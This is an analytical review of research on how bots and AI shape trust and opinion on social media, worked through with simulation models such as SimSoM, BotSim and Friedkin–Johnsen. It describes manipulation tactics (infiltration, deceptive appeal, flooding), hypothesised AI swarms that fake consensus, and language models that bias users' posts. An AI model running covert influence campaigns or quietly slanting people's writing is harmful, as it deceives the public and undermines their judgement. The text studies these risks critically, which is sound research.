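The harm done by warnings that make people doubt true posts as well as false ones depends on how common false posts are. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 news posts in a feed are false, and a campaign of warnings about bots cuts the chance that a reader believes a false post from 30% to 25% and a true one from 70% to 60%. On average, the reader now believes 0.5 fewer false posts and 99 fewer true ones. Researchers who tested only false posts would conclude that the campaign worked. Studies of warnings and labels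 therefore need to include true posts, ideally in roughly the proportion that people see in their feeds.

AI can lower trust even when no bots are present and nobody is lying. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) had 680 Americans talk in groups of five on a simulated social network about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and each of the others had one kind of AI help: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

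All four AI tools made comments longer, with the average going from about 19 words to 29 for the chat assistant. But participants gave more dislikes in all the groups with AI, and they rated comments less informative and lower in quality when group members had the chat assistant or the conversation starters. The researchers think the tools may also have worsened later comments by people who were not using them.

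In groups without AI tools, participants suspected 13.8% of the other members of using AI, compared with 38% to 44% in groups with tools. Much of the suspicion in the groups with tools was correct, since 64% to 94% of members used their group's tool at least once. The 13.8% is the better measure of misplaced distrust, although some people in the groups without tools may have used ChatGPT in another window.

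## Modelling networks that contain bots

Velez and colleagues ran their covert chatbot for eight weeks, and Meta's academic partners cleaned up feeds for about three months. Nobody could run such an experiment for decades, or ethically release a disinformation campaign on half of a country and compare it with the other half. To study effects on that scale, researchers use computer simulations. They fill a network with simulated users who follow simple rules, add bots and record what changes. They can then run the same network with the same random numbers and no bots, which gives them a comparison group that differs only in the bots.

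Researchers call these programs agent-based models, where "agent" means any simulated user, not an AI agent. Some track which messages people pass on, and therefore what appears in feeds, while others track what people think. In both kinds, the results follow from the model's rules, so judging a model mostly means finding the rule that produces its main result.

### What ends up in the feed

Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, built a model called SimSoM on the follower links among 10,006 real Twitter accounts from June 2017. Each simulated user follows about 180 others and has a feed that holds only the 15 most recent messages. At each step the computer picks a user, who either posts something new or reshares a message from the feed, with equal probability. The chance of resharing a particular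 message is

appeal × engagement × recency, divided by the sum of the same product over all 15 messages

Engagement is the number of times the accounts the user follows have shared the message, and recency falls as the message ages. Appeal is a number between 0 and 1. Every message also has a quality between 0 and 1, which represents accuracy or originality and doesn't affect whether people reshare it. The paper's formulas give real users' messages an average quality of about 0.9 and an average appeal of about 0.17.

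The researchers then added 500 fake accounts, which post only messages of zero quality, and varied three tactics. Infiltration is the probability that a given real user follows a given fake account. Deception is the probability that a fake message has the maximum appeal of 1, about six times the average. Flooding means sharing the same message many times so that it seems popular. They measured the average quality of the messages in real users' feeds and compared it with a run without fake accounts.

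At 10% infiltration, average quality fell to less than half. The average user then follows about 50 fake accounts and 180 real ones, so the fakes are 22% of the accounts followed. Feeds end up with much more than 22% junk because people pass it on. Suppose that users reshare at random and that a share *j* of the average feed is junk. Fake accounts supply 22% of the feed, all of it junk. Real users supply the other 78%, half of which is reshares, and a share *j* of those is junk:

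j = 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.5 × j

This gives a *j* of 36%. SimSoM's loss is larger, probably because the fake accounts reshare only one another's messages, which raises each message's engagement count.

Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration is the most harmful tactic. With infiltration at 1%, always using maximum appeal cut quality to about 70%, and sharing fake messages 64 times as often cut it to slightly less than that. All three tactics at full strength cut it to 30%. But the ranking depends on how far the researchers varied each tactic. An operator would want to compare the cost of getting ten times as many followers with the cost of posting 64 times as often, and with a language model, posting more is surely cheaper.

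A 10% infiltration rate is also very high, since it means that about 1,000 of the 10,000 users follow each fake account. Accounts in the fox8 botnet had 74 followers on average, some of them other bots. Even if all 74 had belonged to one community of this size, the rate would have been only 0.7%. On Facebook in 2020, among volunteers who saw any posts from deceptive networks, such posts made up roughly three in 10,000 of the posts they saw. SimSoM's worst runs therefore describe a small community that fake accounts have already heavily infiltrated.

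Fake accounts did less damage when they targeted users with many followers than when they attracted followers at random. Junk collected in the feeds of a few popular users, where the messages competed with one another, and most other people saw little of it. This result depends on the outcome measure, which counts every user's feed equally. An operator who mainly wants to reach journalists or politicians would not mind if few other people saw the junk.

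SimSoM also tracks who saw a message without resharing it, which outsiders can rarely observe on a real platform. About ten times as many simulated users saw a message as reshared it. Messages with ten times as many reshares got about 6.3 times as many views if they came from fake accounts and 3.6 times as many if they came from real ones. Judging by reshares would therefore exaggerate how many more people the most viral messages reached than other messages did, though less so for messages from fake accounts.

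### A model of opinion, worked by hand

People can see junk without believing it, so models of opinion need a rule for how people respond to what they see. Suppose that every person starts with an opinion of 0 on some claim, on a scale from 0 (complete disbelief) to 1 (complete belief). Bots supply 5% of every feed and always express an opinion of 1. In each round, people adopt the average of the opinions in their feed.

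After one round, everyone is at 0.05. In the next round, 95% of the feed comes from people at 0.05 and 5% from bots at 1, so the average is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.0975. Each round closes 5% of the remaining gap to 1. Opinions pass 0.5 in round 14 and 0.9 in round 45, then approach 1.

Now change one rule, so that people keep half of their weight on their starting opinion:

new opinion = 0.5 × starting opinion + 0.5 × average of the feed

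The first three rounds give opinions of 0.025, 0.037 and 0.043, after which they barely change. The final opinion *x* satisfies x = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.95x + 0.05), so x = 0.025 / 0.525, or about 0.048. This is a shift of about a twentieth of the scale, whereas the same bots convert the whole population under the other rule.

The table gives the final opinion for other combinations:

| Weight on starting opinion | Bots supply 1% of the feed | 5% | 20% |
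|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The choice of row largely determines the conclusion. In the top row, the number of bots affects only how long the conversion takes, and one bot post in a million would eventually be enough. In the bottom row, bots could supply a fifth of everything people see and still leave them much closer to 0 than to 1.

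Persuasion experiments make it hard to tell whether people are pulled back to their starting opinions or only average the opinions in their feeds. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, about 40% of the change in their opinions remained, which looks like a pull back to their starting opinions. But people who only averaged their feeds would drift back too, because the others in those feeds hadn't had the conversation.

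The rule with a weight on the starting opinion comes from the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Researchers have tested this model in experiments on people and on real-world data, according to Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026). *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, their paper, uses it to study posts that people write and AI edits. The team had nine language models draft or improve posts on 13 disputed topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. The language models still tended to shift the opinion expressed, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

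In the simplest version of their model, the AI editor moves every post a small part of the way towards a fixed opinion. An editor that moves each post 5% of the way towards 1 has exactly the same effect as bots that supply 5% of every feed, so the table also applies to it. Editing everyone's starting opinion once would change the average by 0.05. If people keep 10% of their weight on their starting opinions, the network increases this change to 0.31, about six times as much. If they keep half, the change is 0.048, so the network doesn't amplify it.

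Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated about 80,000 Twitter users, 60% of whom let a model edit their posts about abortion. The long-run change in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The change was larger when people gave less weight to their starting opinions, which is consistent with the table.

### Silence, weak bots and recommendations

Bots may also change what people say without changing what they think. Researchers at the University of Duisburg-Essen modelled the "spiral of silence", the idea that people who feel outnumbered stop speaking up, which makes their side look even smaller. The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019) reports that they simulated 1,000 users, half on each side of an issue, and that a small number of bots raised the chance of their side prevailing from 50% to 66%.

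In that model, bots making up 2 to 4% of the network could be enough for their side to win two contests out of three. Their side would have won one in two anyway, so the bots changed the result of about one contest in six. Without bots, the side of the best-connected user won 60 to 70% of the time, so a few bots and one very well-connected person had effects of similar size.

In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) tried to explain why bots might matter even though few people have direct contact with them. Their simulated users hold several beliefs, and a user who receives a message about a belief adopts it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs they already have in common with the sender. Suppose Mia and Noah agree on four beliefs out of five. If a bot changes one of those four beliefs in Mia, she and Noah still agree on three, and Noah has a 60% chance of adopting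 the new belief when she sends it to him. If the bot changes three, they agree on only one, and the chance falls to 20%.

A pushy bot therefore wins over its own contacts but cuts them off from their friends. According to *The Strength of Weak Bots*, the model's entry in CoMSES Net's online library of simulations, bots that were more active or better connected generally spread their message less in the long run.

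If this is right, surveys that compare exposed with unexposed users can miss part of the effect, because the unexposed group includes friends of the exposed. But the mechanism depends on people ignoring friends whose views have changed, and ignoring them more the larger the change. The main simulations also arrange users in a ring, each linked to their nearest neighbours, which is far simpler than a real follower network.

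*Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human‑bot interaction* (Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian, 2022) simulates 100 users and a recommendation algorithm that learns from everyone's engagement to predict what each user will react to. When one bot engages with extreme posts, the algorithm learns that such posts are popular and recommends more of them to everybody. Almost all users moved towards more extreme opinions, including those who had no direct contact with the bot.

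Much of this result comes from two of the model's rules. Users are more likely to engage with extreme posts even without a bot, and people who agree make one another more certain. (If two people are each 70% sure of something and treat the other's view as independent evidence, both should become 84% sure.) One bot in 100 users also supplies a noticeable part of the algorithm's training data, but on a platform with 100 million users the same share would take a million bots. The model still shows that bots could affect people who never see their posts, which an experiment that only tracks views of bot posts would miss.

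### How to make everyone a conspiracy theorist

*BotSim* (Ng and Carley, 2026) models both sharing and belief. Its simulated people start out posting accurate information and become conspiracy believers after consuming 72 conspiracy posts. In each round, bots can post twice as much as people, and everyone passes on what they received in the previous round.

With no countermeasures, everybody became a conspiracy believer in about 23 ticks on average, whether bots were a tenth as numerous as people or equally numerous. Ng and Carley conclude that conspiracy beliefs inevitably dominate when nobody opposes the bots. Under their rules this is close to inevitable, because good people pass on both accurate and conspiratorial posts while believers pass on only conspiratorial ones, so accurate information gets scarcer with every conversion. This case belongs in the top row of the table, since nobody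 in the model starts with an opinion strong enough to keep.

Ng and Carley took the number 72 from the middle of a survey-based estimate that people need between about 5 and 139 exposures to form a stable opinion. The average Facebook user whom deceptive networks reached in 2020 saw 4.8 posts from those networks in eight months, and would need ten years to see 72 at that rate. Forming an opinion on a new topic also differs from abandoning an existing opinion for a conspiracy theory.

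The model's main purpose is to compare defences. Bots that corrected false posts delayed the takeover. Bots that posted accurate messages did better, and kept believers in the minority once there were at least 1.6 of these bots for every malicious one. The details need care, because one experiment with correction bots ended with everyone converted, while another that covered some of the same settings never reached that point. The paper also gives the number of simulated people as 1,000 in most places but 100 in one table.

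### The swarm hypothesis

The bots in all these simulations repeat themselves and never learn, but Schroeder and colleagues expect future bots to be more capable. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* emphasises the danger of "synthetic consensus", the illusion that everyone is saying the same thing.

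This could work even on sensible people. Suppose someone is undecided about a claim and sees five accounts support it, each of which would be right 60% of the time. If the accounts belong to five independent people, the odds in favour of the claim are 1.5⁵ to 1, and the reader should be about 88% sure. If one operator runs all five, they count as one opinion at most, and the reader should be no more than 60% sure. Readers could see the repetition when an older botnet posted the same message five times, but a swarm would give each account its own history, style and reasons, which could make the accounts look independent.

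Evidence supports some parts of the hypothesis. Press reports from September 2026 describe agents that opened accounts and coordinated messages on several platforms, and in Lu and colleagues' experiment three unanimous bot comments made people noticeably worse at judging news. No one has clearly documented a swarm that runs a campaign at scale and adapts it without close supervision, or measured how months of manufactured agreement affect a community's beliefs.

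The hypothesis also relies on simulation. Stuff's *swarms of ai bots can sway people* (2026) describes a study that simulated swarms of inauthentic accounts and found infiltration to be by far the most effective tactic. The article adds that swarms can then create the illusion of broad agreement. The infiltration finding matches SimSoM's, but SimSoM's simulated users have no opinions, and Truong and colleagues say they explored only whether fake accounts lower the quality of information, not whether they can bring people to a particular view. The claim that infiltration lets swarms create an illusion of agreement therefore needs separate evidence.

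Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms may run millions of small experiments on their audience and quickly copy whatever works. This is plausible for engagement, which an agent can count. Beliefs are much harder to optimise, because an agent usually can't see them. It would learn which posts get likes, but people may like posts they already agree with.

They also use the Russian operation of 2016 to show the limits of human labour, since writing posts by hand was slow and expensive. But most of the operation's audience was also already partisan, and more posts for the same people would not have changed that. A swarm would have to win followers among undecided people, who are less interested in politics and may not want political accounts in their feeds. If agents could do this by talking about fishing on a fishing forum for a year, the old null results would be weak evidence about their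 effects. Velez and colleagues' covert assistant is the nearest test so far, and it had trouble even getting the political topic to come up.

### Simulated users that can read

Formulas can't represent what a post says. In their review *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note that traditional models have largely ignored opinions expressed as text, and that language models may change this. A researcher can give a language model a persona, such as a 58-year-old Republican nurse from Ohio, show it a feed and ask what it would like, share or write.

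Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built such a network in *Can We Fix Social Media?* Their users could post, repost and follow one another. Even on this simple platform, partisan echo chambers formed, a small elite got most of the attention, and polarised voices spread further than others. The researchers then tried six remedies, including a chronological feed, but the improvements were modest and some outcomes got worse.

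These patterns resemble real social media, possibly because the simulation captures their causes. But language models are also trained on a great deal of text about social media, including research on echo chambers, so they may be reproducing patterns described in that text. Changing the platform's rules helps to distinguish these explanations only if the models respond to unfamiliar rules as people would.

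Larooij and Törnberg criticised the whole approach in a review from the same year, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* Many of the studies they examined checked their simulations only by judging whether the behaviour looked believable. The reviewers found that even the most careful checks fell short, and argued that language models may make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse. In the worked opinion model, anyone can see that the weight on the starting opinion drives the result, but nobody can read off a rule that is inside a language model.

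If 1,000 simulated users all run on one model, a consensus among them could also come from the model's leanings rather than from the bots being studied. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies shifted people's posts in largely similar directions. To tell whether bots caused the consensus, a researcher would have to run the same population without bots many times.

### Checking a model against real data

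A model can reproduce real data and still be wrong about the cause. The Indiana group behind SimSoM published an early model, without bots, that seemed to explain why true and false news were about equally popular on Facebook. The group later found an error in the analysis and retracted the paper. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) then reported that the model could not produce equal popularity without bots but could with a few.

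That earlier version of SimSoM also predicted a sudden drop in quality once people followed about 1% of the bots. With more bots or more deceptive messages, false stories spread further than true ones in the model, as Vosoughi and colleagues had found on Twitter. The model can fit either result by adjusting two parameters, so matching them is weak evidence for it, though Lou and colleagues see covering several findings with one model as a strength. To test the model, researchers would have to measure infiltration and deception separately and then check whether it predicted popularity correctly.

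Their other comparison has a similar weakness. In both the simulation and Shao and colleagues' Twitter data, human shares of low-quality material rose more than proportionally with bot shares. But if Botometer mistook many enthusiastic people for bots, the model reproduces a pattern that bots didn't cause.

The worked opinion model shows how large this kind of error can be. Everyone's opinion settles at 0.31 when bots supply 5% of the feed and people give 10% weight to their starting opinions. It also settles there when bots supply 1% and the weight is about 2%, or when bots supply 20% and the weight is about 31%. A researcher who observed only the final opinion could not tell which of the three shares the bots had supplied. Opinions approach 0.31 at a different speed in each case, but this helps only if the researcher knows how long a round lasts, which the models seldom specify.

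SimSoM takes several of its settings from data, including the real follower network and the even split between new posts and reshares. Its main omission is posts from strangers, which now fill much of the feed on X and other platforms. SimSoM's users see only messages from accounts they follow. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could change which tactics work. Infiltration may matter less where an account doesn't need followers to reach people, and fake engagement may matter more.

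The best test of these models would be to predict the results of an experiment that the modellers had not seen. Meta's removal of reshares from some users' feeds in 2020 is a good candidate. A sharing model should be able to predict how much those users' exposure fell, and an opinion model should predict that their attitudes hardly changed over three months.

Many other models would pass, however, and they could still disagree about the long run. Suppose bots supply 0.03% of what people see, about the share that deceptive networks had in exposed Facebook users' feeds in 2020, and each round lasts a week. If people average the opinions in their feeds, their own opinions move by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale in three months and by 14 points in ten years. If they keep half their weight on their starting opinions, they never move by more than 0.03 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points,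 an experiment would need about 93,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.4-point change, so a three-month study of 16,000 people would be too small to distinguish the two models.
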